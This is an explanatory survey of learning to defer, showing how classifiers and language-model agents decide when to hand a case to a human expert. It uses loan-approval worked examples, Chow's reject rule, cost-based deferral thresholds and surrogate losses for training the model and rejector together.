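# Learning to Defer: When Automated Systems Should Hand Decisions to People

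## Handing decisions from a machine to a person: the basic ideas

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning concerned with systems that can either decide a case themselves or pass it to someone else, usually a person. Researchers train the model and the rule for passing cases on together, so that machine and person jointly make good decisions without using too much time or money. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, names healthcare, finance and autonomous driving as areas where such a rule matters, because models there often fail on difficult or unfamiliar inputs. In the 1950s, before the field had a name, engineers building machines to read printed characters already needed a policy for smudged letters. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through long tasks and sometimes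 need a person's help.

### A lender, a model and two loan officers

Suppose a lender receives 200 loan applications a day. A model reads each application, predicts whether the applicant would repay, and approves or declines it accordingly. The lender also employs two loan officers, who together can review 40 a day.

The *classifier* is the part of the system that produces the answer. The officer is the *expert*, which in this field means whoever receives the case and does not imply that their decisions are correct. A third component, the *rejector*, determines whether the classifier or the officer decides each application. Its name comes from older work on machines that "rejected" inputs they could not read, and an application sent to an officer has not been turned down. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set up the problem with these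 three parts. They also allow for an expert who has information the model lacks, such as an officer who can telephone an applicant's employer.

To *defer* is to pass the whole decision to the expert, whose answer is final. When a machine *abstains* instead, it gives no answer and incurs a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case afterwards or how well they do it.

The choice depends on two costs. The *error cost* is the loss from a wrong final decision. In this example, it is 1,000 dollars whether the lender makes a bad loan or turns away a good customer, though a real lender would assign different costs to those two mistakes. The *review cost* is the cost of having the expert review one case, here 50 dollars.

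If the classifier decides everything, it gets 20 of the day's 200 applications wrong, which costs the lender 20,000 dollars. If the officers decide everything, they make only 10 mistakes, which cost 10,000 dollars, but their reviews cost another 10,000 dollars. The total is the same, and the lender would need five times as much officer time as it has.

The gain comes from choosing which applications to send. Suppose 40 of them are difficult, perhaps because the applicants are self-employed and have irregular incomes. The classifier makes 16 of its 20 mistakes on these, where the officers would make 4. On the other 160, the classifier makes 4 mistakes and the officers would make 6. A rejector that sends exactly the difficult 40 to the officers leaves 8 mistakes and a total bill of 10,000 dollars, half of what either extreme costs, though no real rejector would pick them out so accurately.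 The classifier and the officers together also make fewer mistakes than either would alone, which researchers call *complementarity*.

A system can fail by deferring too little, which lets errors through, or by deferring too much, which saves no work. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes the same two failures in language-model agents and includes loan approval among its test tasks. Too much deferral is easier to notice because files immediately pile up on the loan officers' desks. Too little may not become apparent until borrowers stop paying months later, and if the lender wrongly declined someone, the mistake may never be discovered.

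In most designs, the rejector looks for awkward applications by starting from the classifier's own estimate of the chance that it is right. These estimates are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that the classifier is right on about 80% of the applications to which it attaches 80%. An overconfident classifier keeps cases that it should pass on, while an underconfident one sends the officers too many. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how to measure doubt in AI systems, point out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. The lender's classifier is right on 180 applications in 200, so it would be calibrated if it attached 90% to every one of them, but the rejector could not use those estimates to choose which 40 to send.

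### Who starts the handover

In deferral, the automated system chooses which cases to hand over, and the person sees only those cases. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an application outside the 40 deferred, no officer reviews it.

With *override*, the machine decides, a person watches, and the decision takes effect unless the person steps in. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls this human overseeing. It separates this from the family that includes deferral, in which either the machine or the person, never both, decides a given case. An officer with the power of override can catch a mistake that deferral misses because the machine was confident. But the officer has to look at a decision to object to it, so the lender needs someone to review every case under watch, including the many where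 nothing is wrong.

A machine can also just *advise*. The officer then decides every application with the model's recommendation on the screen, and may ignore it. Judges who receive risk scores from a computer work like this. Mozannar and Sontag call it the reverse of their own setting, since the expert accepts or rejects the classifier's answer without a learned rejector to choose between them. Advice may improve decisions, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases the officer must decide, and people can come to follow the recommendation by habit. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, overseers should be aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output and should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" it.

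Because of this distinction, an experiment on whether doctors follow a computer's advice provides little evidence about whether a rejector would have sent them the right patients.

Systems in use mix these arrangements. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) runs a scoring system for mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration insures, and HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page describes its two outputs. "Refer" means that a human underwriter must assess the loan, which is almost pure deferral. "Accept" means that the agency will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, unless its handbook calls for a "manual downgrade", which sends the accepted loan back to human review. The lender may not accept or deny a loan based on the score alone, so even an "Accept" is partly advice.

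### Questions, approval requests and handoffs

The classifier makes one decision per application, while a language-model agent takes many actions. It uses tools to run programs, look things up or send messages, one after another, until the task is done. An agent at the same lender might collect payslips, write to the applicant, order a credit check, draft an offer and send it. At any point it may *escalate*, that is, turn to a person. It can do so in three ways, which require different things of the officer.

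An agent asks a *question* when it needs missing information. For example, the applicant lists two incomes, one from a seasonal job, and the agent asks the officer whether the lender counts seasonal income. The officer answers and the agent carries on. Lin and colleagues distinguish clarification from deferral because the agent keeps control of the task when it asks for clarification.

With an *approval request*, the agent has its next step ready and asks for permission to take it. For example, it has drafted the offer, which the lender cannot easily withdraw once it is sent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, recommends explicit human confirmation before any irreversible action, such as sending emails, deleting files or making purchases. The kind of action triggers the request, so an approval request can be right even when the agent is almost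 certainly correct, which is not true of a question.

In a *handoff*, the agent gives up the task. For example, if the payslips look forged, the agent passes the whole file to an officer, who finishes the job. This is the closest of the three to deferral, but the officer takes over a half-finished task. The applicant may already have received two emails and a promise of an answer by Friday, and the officer has to find that out before deciding anything.

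Writers on agents use terms such as "escalation" and "handoff" differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic checks, includes a test of whether a customer-service agent has escalated. The test counts connecting the customer to a human operator or opening a ticket for a human specialist, but not asking the customer a clarifying question or giving out a phone number. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for recording joint work by people and agents, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) instead log approval, override, abstention, escalation and handoff as separate events. Their "handoff" also covers one shift of workers passing a job to the next. They insist that the record distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from silence, a timeout or a crash, since many current systems cannot tell these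 apart.

The kinds also overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorts the reasons Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work and turns to its user. Some stops are plainly questions, such as those to clarify a vague request, and others are requests for approval before an action. The most common reason is to offer the user a choice between possible approaches, which is partly a question about what the user wants and partly a request for permission to go ahead. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent asks for clarification as needed and requires permission to run commands or edit files, and the user can also override it by pausing or stopping it at any time.

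### From character readers to language-model agents

The formal study of the subject began with machines that read text. Poor printing and electrical noise corrupt characters, so a machine that must identify every character will get some wrong. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading as a problem in statistical decision theory and gave the machine the option of rejecting a character. One design goal was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for rejecting and a general relation between errors and rejections, which let a designer calculate how much accuracy would improve if the machine rejected more characters. The calculation treated all rejections as equally undesirable and ignored the mistakes of a clerk who might type in the rejected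 characters by hand.

Work on office software began to take the person into account, at first as someone a program could annoy. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program may take the next step.) At a low probability LookOut did nothing, at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, and in between it asked the user. Horvitz took into account the harm of bothering a user needlessly, and noted that unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task. In the terms of the loan example, the review cost changes with what the officer is doing. Users could also start or dismiss the service themselves, so the design did not depend on the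 program guessing right. Agents now have to handle uncertainty both about what the user wants, as LookOut did, and about the correct answer, as Chow's machine did.

LookOut had one user, sitting at the screen, whereas a system called Electric Elves helped a whole research group at the University of Southern California with its daily business. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe drew on it in their 2002 paper *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each researcher had a software assistant that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its owner to give a talk or order lunch. An assistant often did not know whether its owner would reach a meeting on time. The owner knew, but might not reply while colleagues waited in the room. Scerri and colleagues criticised earlier methods for making the handover a single rigid choice between acting alone and passing control to a person and waiting. They proposed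 planning several transfers of control in advance, with steps such as postponing the meeting to gain time.

The name "learning to defer" comes from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model either predicts or outputs PASS, and after a PASS an outside decision-maker answers. They extended Chow's option by taking into account the decision-maker's own record, since people who take over a case can be biased or inconsistent, and can do worse than the machine on the cases that are hard for it. They imagine a model for detecting melanoma that does badly on a rare unpigmented form of the disease. If the doctor does even worse on that form, the model should answer even when it is uncertain. On an illness that the doctor knows well, the model should pass more cases than it would based on its uncertainty alone. The same reasoning applies to fairness, so a less biased model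 should defer less often on cases from a group that the human decision-maker is biased against. Madras and colleagues showed that the older approach is the special case of theirs in which the expert performs equally well on every example. Mozannar and Sontag later proposed a sounder way to train the classifier and the rejector together. They cited content moderation as a current use, in which software removes the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest.

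A loan classifier has one obvious point at which to defer, but a language-model agent does not, because each tool call or committed change is also an implicit choice not to escalate, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe. Lin and colleagues trace the development from Chow through learning to defer to these agents, and note that the available alternatives, their costs and the chance of undoing a mistake can all change while an agent is working. An agent also doesn't have to stop work when it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a 2026 paper, models several agents that share one person's attention. Each can search existing records for the information it lacks, continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, or send the person a question. For example, the lender's agent can order the credit check while it waits to hear whether seasonal income counts.

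## When deferring beats acting

A system should hand over a case when doing so has a lower expected loss than answering it. The simplest form of this choice has a fixed penalty for rejecting, as in Chow's character reader.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the machine's best guess at a smudged letter has a 90% chance of being right, and an error costs 100. Guessing then costs 10 on average, so the machine should reject the letter only if the penalty for rejecting is below 10. In general, a guess that is right with probability p costs (1 − p) × error cost, and the machine should abstain when

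p < 1 − penalty / error cost

Under Chow's rule, a machine with an error cost of 100 and an abstention penalty of 5 answers only when it is at least 95% sure. With a penalty of 20, it answers when it is at least 80% sure. If there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a machine whose penalty exceeds half the error cost never abstains. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which the penalty can differ from case to case.

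To apply the rule, the system only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true chance is 88% or 96%. Small errors in the system's estimates therefore matter only for cases close to the threshold.

### Adding the expert

Deferral replaces Chow's fixed penalty with the expected cost of giving a particular case to a particular expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) splits this cost into separate terms for the review fee and the expert's mistakes.

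For a single case, let m be the model's chance of being right, h the expert's chance, E the error cost and R the review cost. Then:

- acting costs (1 − m) × E
- deferring costs (1 − h) × E + R

Deferring is cheaper when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by E and rearranging gives the deferral rule:

m < h − R/E

Deferring beats acting when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Mozannar and Sontag proved the version without a review cost, in which the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, and noted that the analysis easily extends to include a cost per query. The rule is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other rule using the same information has a lower expected cost, provided the probabilities are correct.

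If the expert never makes mistakes, h is 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − R/E, which is Chow's rule with the review cost as the penalty. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive this threshold for language-model agents and prove that it is the only one that minimises expected cost. If an error costs four times as much as the person's labour, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Their analysis defines the correct answer as whatever the person would have chosen, so the expert is always right. Their loan task fits this definition because the model predicts whether the lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. For a lender that cares about repayment, the loan officers can be wrong and h is below 1.

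### Why the more confident case may be the one to defer

The next two cases assume an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, the same ratio as the lender's $1,000 and $50.

| Case | Model right | Expert right | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 40 | 45 + 5 = 50 |
| B | 90% | 99% | 10 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The model is much less sure about case A than case B, but it should answer case A because the expert is even less likely to be right. It should defer case B because, although it is quite likely to be right, the expert is almost certain to be, and the improvement is worth more than the fee. The model should defer when its confidence is below 50% in case A (55 − 5) or below 94% in case B (99 − 5).

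No single cutoff on the model's confidence gets both cases right, because any cutoff high enough to defer B also defers A. The deferral rule costs 46 for the pair. Never deferring costs 50, and a cutoff of 95%, which would be correct for a perfect expert, defers both cases and costs 56. A cutoff of 80% costs the most, 60, because it defers A, which the expert is bad at, and keeps B.

The rule also determines how often the system defers, so no one has to set a quota. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) tests this on weather data from Jena, Germany, by raising the fee for consulting an outside expert. At a fee of 0.8, the system consulted an expert on 60.6% of rounds, and its total cost was 3.078, against 3.290 for the best competing method. At a fee of 6.4, its total cost was 4.183, the same as never deferring, compared with 8.898 for always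 deferring.

### Where the premises fail

The derivation assumes that both probabilities are known, that the costs are known and additive, that the expert's answer is final, and that the cases are independent.

The result in Case B depends heavily on the expert being right 99% of the time. If the true figure is 93%, deferring has an expected loss of 12, which is more than the expected loss from acting. An expert's accuracy can change by more than that within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Suppose those figures were the radiologists' chances of being right on a particular scan, and the loss from a review was again 5% of the loss from an error. A model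 with a 70% chance of being right should then defer the scan in the early morning but decide it itself a few hours later.

Errors in the model's own probability estimates do similar damage. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the same amount, so a model that should defer below 95% but overstates its chance of being correct by five points keeps every case where the true chance is above 90%. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class.

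The example also treats every error as equally bad, which is true of few real decisions. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They counted a doctor's decision as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to have a bad outcome or discharged one who did not. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 7 on a standard risk scale, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome, and under the simple rule only 73% would have been admitted.

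About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome, so for every 1,000 patients the doctors would miss about 4 and admit about 440 unnecessarily, while the rule would miss about 113 and admit about 93 unnecessarily. The doctors' decisions are better if missing a patient is more than a little over three times as bad as admitting one unnecessarily, and most people would consider it far worse than that.

When costs differ like this, a single confidence threshold no longer works, and the system has to compare expected costs. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that the rejection thresholds for the two classes then differ. Suppose a missed patient costs 100, an unnecessary admission costs 10, and abstaining costs 5. If q is the chance that the patient needs the hospital, the expected cost is 100 × q for discharge and 10 × (1 − q) for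 admission. The system should discharge when q is below 5%, admit when it is above 50%, and abstain in between. If both errors cost 100, it would abstain whenever q is between 5% and 95%.

A harder problem arises when the costs fall on different people. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's analysis, the same person pays for both the review and the error. Here, the lender pays for its officers' time, but much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the lender 100 dollars in lost profit and the applicant 900. If the lender counts only its own loss and assumes that its officers are perfect, the threshold is 1 − 50/100, or 50%, and no refusal goes to review. Counting both losses raises the threshold to 95%. Someone therefore has to decide whose losses to include before anyone can apply the rule.

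A fixed review cost is also inaccurate if files queue up, because each file then delays the rest, and the fortieth of the day doesn't cost the same as the first.

Treating the expert's answer as final wastes useful answers whose errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose it is always 3 degrees too high, while the system's own forecast is usually off by 2. Deferring to the outside forecast unchanged would make the result worse, but consulting it and subtracting 3 degrees would make the result nearly perfect.

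Montreuil and colleagues' system learns such corrections, and buys an answer when it expects the corrected version to be worth the fee. On all four test datasets, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On the Jena data, its total cost was 3.71, compared with 4.02 for the best of the others. When the researchers raised the fee fiftyfold, the system went from buying answers on 96% of rounds to 0.1%. The experts in these tests were forecasting programs and simulations, whose biases are probably steadier than a person's.

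Cases are not independent when they share one source of doubt. Suppose 30 loan applicants all work at the same factory. The model gives each a 96% chance of repaying, and the remaining 4% is the chance that the factory closes and all 30 default. With an error cost of 100, a review cost of 5 and a perfect officer, the rule leaves every application to the model, because acting has an expected cost of only 4. But the 30 loans together have an expected loss of 120, and one phone call to the factory, costing the same as one review, could remove nearly all of it. The errors of language-model agents are linked in a similar way because, as Lin and colleagues note, each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs.

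### How a person can beat the best possible model

A model with unlimited training data would still make mistakes, because applicants with identical files can behave differently. Suppose 70% of the self-employed applicants with a certain file repay their loans. The best possible model approves all of them and is right 70% of the time. An officer who phones each applicant's main client and finds out whether the contract will continue might be right 95% of the time. More files of the same kind would not help the model, because they don't contain what the officer learned by phone.

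Private information of this kind is the strongest reason to defer to a person once the model is good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) draws on research dating back to the 1950s that compares clinical judgment with statistical prediction. It concludes that automation is likely to do better when the person and the model have roughly the same information. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) allows that an expert with the same information can also have an advantage, by applying a decision rule that the chosen type of model cannot represent.

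Alur and colleagues devised a test for private information and applied it to the emergency-room doctors. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, then swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors had no useful information beyond those inputs, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have made the decisions worse in 42 and better in only 2. The doctors were evidently using something the score leaves out, possibly whether the patient takes blood thinners. The test assumes that the doctor's decision does not affect the outcome, which is questionable when the decision is whether to admit someone to hospital.

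These same doctors were right less often than the score, so an expert can be less accurate than a model overall and still have information that no model trained on the same inputs could supply. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) applies this in a method that uses human judgment to separate cases that the model cannot distinguish.

Private information also makes the rejector's job harder, because it has to decide whether to defer before anyone has made the phone call. Suppose an officer knows half of the applicants with identical files, and is right about 99% of those but only 71% of the strangers. The rejector cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to use the officer's average accuracy, 85%. If the model is right 90% of the time on both groups, the rejector keeps every case. The officer then never sees the files of the applicants they know, although deferring those cases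 would cost 6 each instead of 10.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a rejector that lacks the expert's information generally can't avoid this loss. The loss disappears only if the missing information never changes whether the model or the expert is the better choice. They also point out that the rejector needs a more detailed picture of the expert's knowledge as that knowledge becomes finer, but a rejector with a complete picture might make the expert unnecessary.

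### Combining the two judgments

Deferral uses either the model's judgment or the expert's in each case and discards the other. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, constructed an example in which this lowers accuracy. Each case has one of four labels, determined by two yes-or-no facts together. The model has access to one fact and the expert to the other. Each can narrow the labels to two but then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better than 50%, while a system that combines the two facts is always right.

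In an alternative called "learning to ask", a second model takes in both the case and the expert's input, and a selection rule determines when to consult the expert. The rule compares expected losses, as in deferral, but uses the second model's loss in place of the expert's. Deferral is the special case in which the second model repeats the expert's answer, so a well-trained combination should never do worse than deferral for the same number of consultations.

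*PLACO* (2026) argues that deferral is not enough when people are expensive and fallible, and describes a method that Kerrigan and colleagues proposed for combining a model's judgment with an expert's. The method multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by the chance that the expert would have said what they did if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, but a loan officer predicts a default, and the officer is right 80% of the time both for applicants who repay and for those who default. The weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for repayment and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for default, so the combined chance of repayment is 69% and the lender approves the loan. Under deferral, the lender would have followed the officer and refused it. If the model had started at 60%, the combined chance of repayment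 would be 27%, and the lender would refuse the loan under either method.

This formula assumes that the model and the expert make mistakes independently. If the officer has read only the file that the model processed, the officer's agreement adds little, but the formula counts it as new evidence. In the example, a model at 90% and an officer who agrees give a combined 97%, even if 90% was the best estimate anyone could draw from the file.

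Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this double counting in tests on photographs, where people and the model worked from the same images. The best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combined predictions. In a test on skin lesions, they simulated an expert who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the model had only the image. This time, the best-calibrated model produced the best combined predictions. Combining therefore depends on private information, even though such information causes trouble for a rejector.

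The gain also depends on how much the expert communicates. Pugnana and colleagues tested their method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined for four conditions by at least three physicians. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, combining did no better than deferring. When the expert instead gave a probability for each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5%. The largest gain came when the expert was consulted on 90% of the images, so it saved little of the expert's time. Each probability was the share of physicians who had reported that condition, which is more information than a single doctor could have supplied.

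The system can also give information to the expert. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses an expert and, if the advice is worth its fee, a source of advice to show that expert before they answer. It estimates the expected cost of every pairing of expert and advice, including no advice, adds the known fees, and picks the pairing with the lowest total.

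## Training the model and the rejector together

The deferral rule compares a fixed model's chance of being right with the expert's. But training determines which cases the model handles well, and the most useful model depends on who receives the cases it defers.

### Why a model trained alone can be the wrong one

Suppose a lender makes business loans, and 60% of the applications come from shops and 40% from farms. Its loan officer, who used to run a shop, is always right about shops but right only half the time about farms. The lender's model is too small to learn both kinds. It can learn to judge one perfectly, but it then guesses on the other and gets half of those right. Having the officer review an application costs nothing.

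If the lender trains the model without the rejector, the model learns to judge shops. That makes it right on 80% of applications (all the shops and half the farms), while learning to judge farms would make it right on only 70%. Adding a rejector afterwards can't raise the team's accuracy above 80%, however it divides the applications, because the model and the officer are both right about every shop and both do no better than chance on farms.

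If the lender trains the model and the rejector together, the model learns to assess farms, the rejector sends every shop to the officer, and the team is always right.

| The model learns | Model alone | Team with the best rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 80% | 80% |
| Farms | 70% | 100% |

Joint training improves the team's decisions but makes the model less accurate on its own, so the lender depends more on its officer. If she is away, the jointly trained model gets 30% of applications wrong, compared with 20% for the model trained alone.

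Mozannar and Sontag use an example of this kind to argue against what they call the confidence method. That method trains a classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the expert looks more reliable than the classifier. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, which can fit the smaller of two groups, and the expert already handles the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained for average accuracy across both groups probably fits neither.

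The advantage of joint training disappears when the model is flexible enough. If the model could learn both shops and farms, training would not have to favor one over the other. For a model without any limits, the best answer to each case is the most probable one, whether or not an expert is available. The lender may still gain from deferring, because the officer may know things that aren't in the file, but it can train the classifier without considering her.

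In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) bounded the accuracy lost through separate training. They measure a model's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models of that type can label in every possible way. If the classifier has dimension d, then for some combination of data and expert, separate training lowers accuracy by at least 1/(d + 1). That is 10 percentage points for a dimension of 9 and a tenth of a point for a dimension of 999. These are worst cases, but the gap also shrank in a test on photographs when the researchers enlarged the classifier. Separate training can be more accurate than joint training when the expert has answered only a few of the training cases, since the classifier can still learn from the rest.

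### The joint loss

Let r be 1 if the rejector defers a case and 0 if the model keeps it. Measured in units of the error cost, the loss on that case is

loss = (1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([expert wrong] + R/E)

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. As before, R/E is the review cost divided by the error cost. Joint training looks for the classifier and rejector that together have the lowest average loss over past cases. Each case must include the file, the correct answer and the expert's answer.

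This average is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn through many small changes to their weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Here, a small change usually leaves every decision the same, so the loss stays flat and gives no direction until a decision flips and the loss jumps. Which cases the classifier should learn also depends on which ones the rejector keeps, and that choice should in turn depend on what the classifier has learned.

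Training a classifier and a rejector together is hard even when each draws only a single straight boundary. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that, even when an error-free pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than random guessing unless NP = RP, meaning that a fast randomised algorithm exists for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. When there is no expert to defer to, an efficient algorithm can find an error-free straight boundary if one exists.

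In their proof, the expert always answers "no". The team therefore answers "yes" only if a case lies on the "yes" side of the classifier's boundary and the "keep" side of the rejector's. Training this team requires finding both boundaries at once from examples that show only their combined effect, a problem other researchers had already shown to be hard.

In practice, researchers minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count.

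### Deferral as one more output

An ordinary classifier produces a score for each label. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Mozannar and Sontag add one more score, for deferring. A loan model then has three outputs: "repay", "default" and "defer". Once trained, the system chooses the output with the largest share.

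During training, the loss on a case is

loss = −log(share of the correct label) − [expert right] × log(share of "defer")

If the expert got the case wrong, the second term is zero and training raises only the share of the correct label, as in any classifier. If the expert got it right, training raises the shares of both the correct label and "defer". Because all the shares must add up to 1, a larger share for one leaves less for the other.

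In the earlier example, 70% of the self-employed applicants with identical files repay, and the officer who phones their main clients is right 95% of the time. Averaged over these applicants, the loss puts a weight of 0.7 on "repay", 0.3 on "default" and 0.95 on "defer". The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 1.95, so the shares are 36%, 15% and 49%, and the system defers.

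The same division, by 1 plus the expert's chance of being right, applies to every output, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best label. This is the deferral rule without a review cost. It is also the core of the proof that the loss is *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising it gives the best classifier and rejector.

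A review cost complicates the training. In Mozannar and Sontag's general version, each option's weight is how far its cost falls below the highest cost of any option. When the expert is wrong and also charges a fee, deferring costs more than choosing a wrong label, so even wrong labels get a small positive weight.

Suppose the fee is 5% of the error cost, the expert is right half the time, and there are 100 possible labels. Each label then gets an extra weight of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 on average. These extra weights add up to 2.5, while the information about which label is correct has a total weight of 1. This makes the correct label stand out less, so the classifier can *underfit*, meaning it fails to learn things it has the capacity to learn.

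According to *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Narasimhan and colleagues traced this fault to the fee in 2022. They addressed it by working out the deferral rule after training the classifier. A 2024 method keeps training in one stage and uses the model's intermediate predictions to remove the unwanted weight.

### One yes-or-no question per output

The softmax share for "defer" is also a poor estimate of the expert's accuracy. In the example, the expert is right 95% of the time, but the share is only 49%. Dividing the share by 1 minus itself recovers the correct figure, since 0.487/0.513 is 0.95. But if the network is overconfident and gives "defer" a share of 60%, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 150%.

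Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others.

Their alternative treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The loan model has to answer whether the applicant will repay, whether the applicant will default, and whether the officer will be right. A function called the sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other scores. The loss adds up the penalties for all the questions:

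- −log(output) for the correct label
- −log(1 − output) for every other label
- −log("defer" output) if the expert was right, or −log(1 − "defer" output) if the expert was wrong

For the applicants with identical files, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.95. The system again takes the largest. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too.

On the photographs, the estimates of the expert's accuracy differed from the observed frequencies by 3.01% on average. With softmax, the average difference was 7.58%, even after the researchers lowered every estimate above 100% to 100%. This also made the expert look infallible on many photographs. In a test on skin lesions, the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's errors fell from 26.7 to 8.0.

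One-vs-all has its own drawback. Its outputs for the labels need not add up to 1, so they can show how likely the top label is to be right but do not give a proper distribution over all the labels. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, proved that any consistent loss of this form can produce impossible estimates if it treats "defer" as interchangeable with the labels, so softmax is not the cause. Their loss applies softmax only to the labels and estimates the expert's accuracy with a separate function that stays between 0 and 1.

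### Where consistency stops helping

Consistency applies to a model that can represent any function. In the shops and farms example, training the small model with the consistent softmax loss leads to the 80% team.

The reason is that the softmax loss contains a term for the correct label on every application, including those that the officer gets right. Learning shops lowers that term on 60 applications in 100, while learning farms lowers it by the same amount on only 40. The loss is therefore lower if the model learns shops, even though the officer doesn't need the model's help with shops. The one-vs-all loss has the same defect.

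Mozannar and Sontag allow for this with an adjustable weight, α, on the label term when the expert is right. Their standard loss has α = 1. If α is 0.25, the 60 shops count for only 15. Of the 40 farms, the 20 the officer gets wrong count in full and the 20 the officer gets right count for 5, for a total of 25. The model now learns farms, and the team is always right. But this fix gives up the consistency guarantee because, as Verma and Nalisnick point out, the loss is consistent only when α is exactly 1.

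The same thing happened in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments. On 200 simulated problems with linear models, their loss beat the confidence method by 6.39 percentage points on average with α = 0, but only matched it with α = 1.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore designed a loss around a different guarantee, *realizable consistency*: if the allowed types of model include an error-free pair, minimising the loss finds one. On each case, their loss is

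loss = −2 × log(share of the correct label + [expert right] × share of "defer")

The two shares are now inside one logarithm. When the officer is right about a shop, a "defer" share of 100% brings the loss to zero even if the model hasn't learned to judge shops. The total loss can reach zero only if the team is always right, so the team with 100% accuracy minimizes it.

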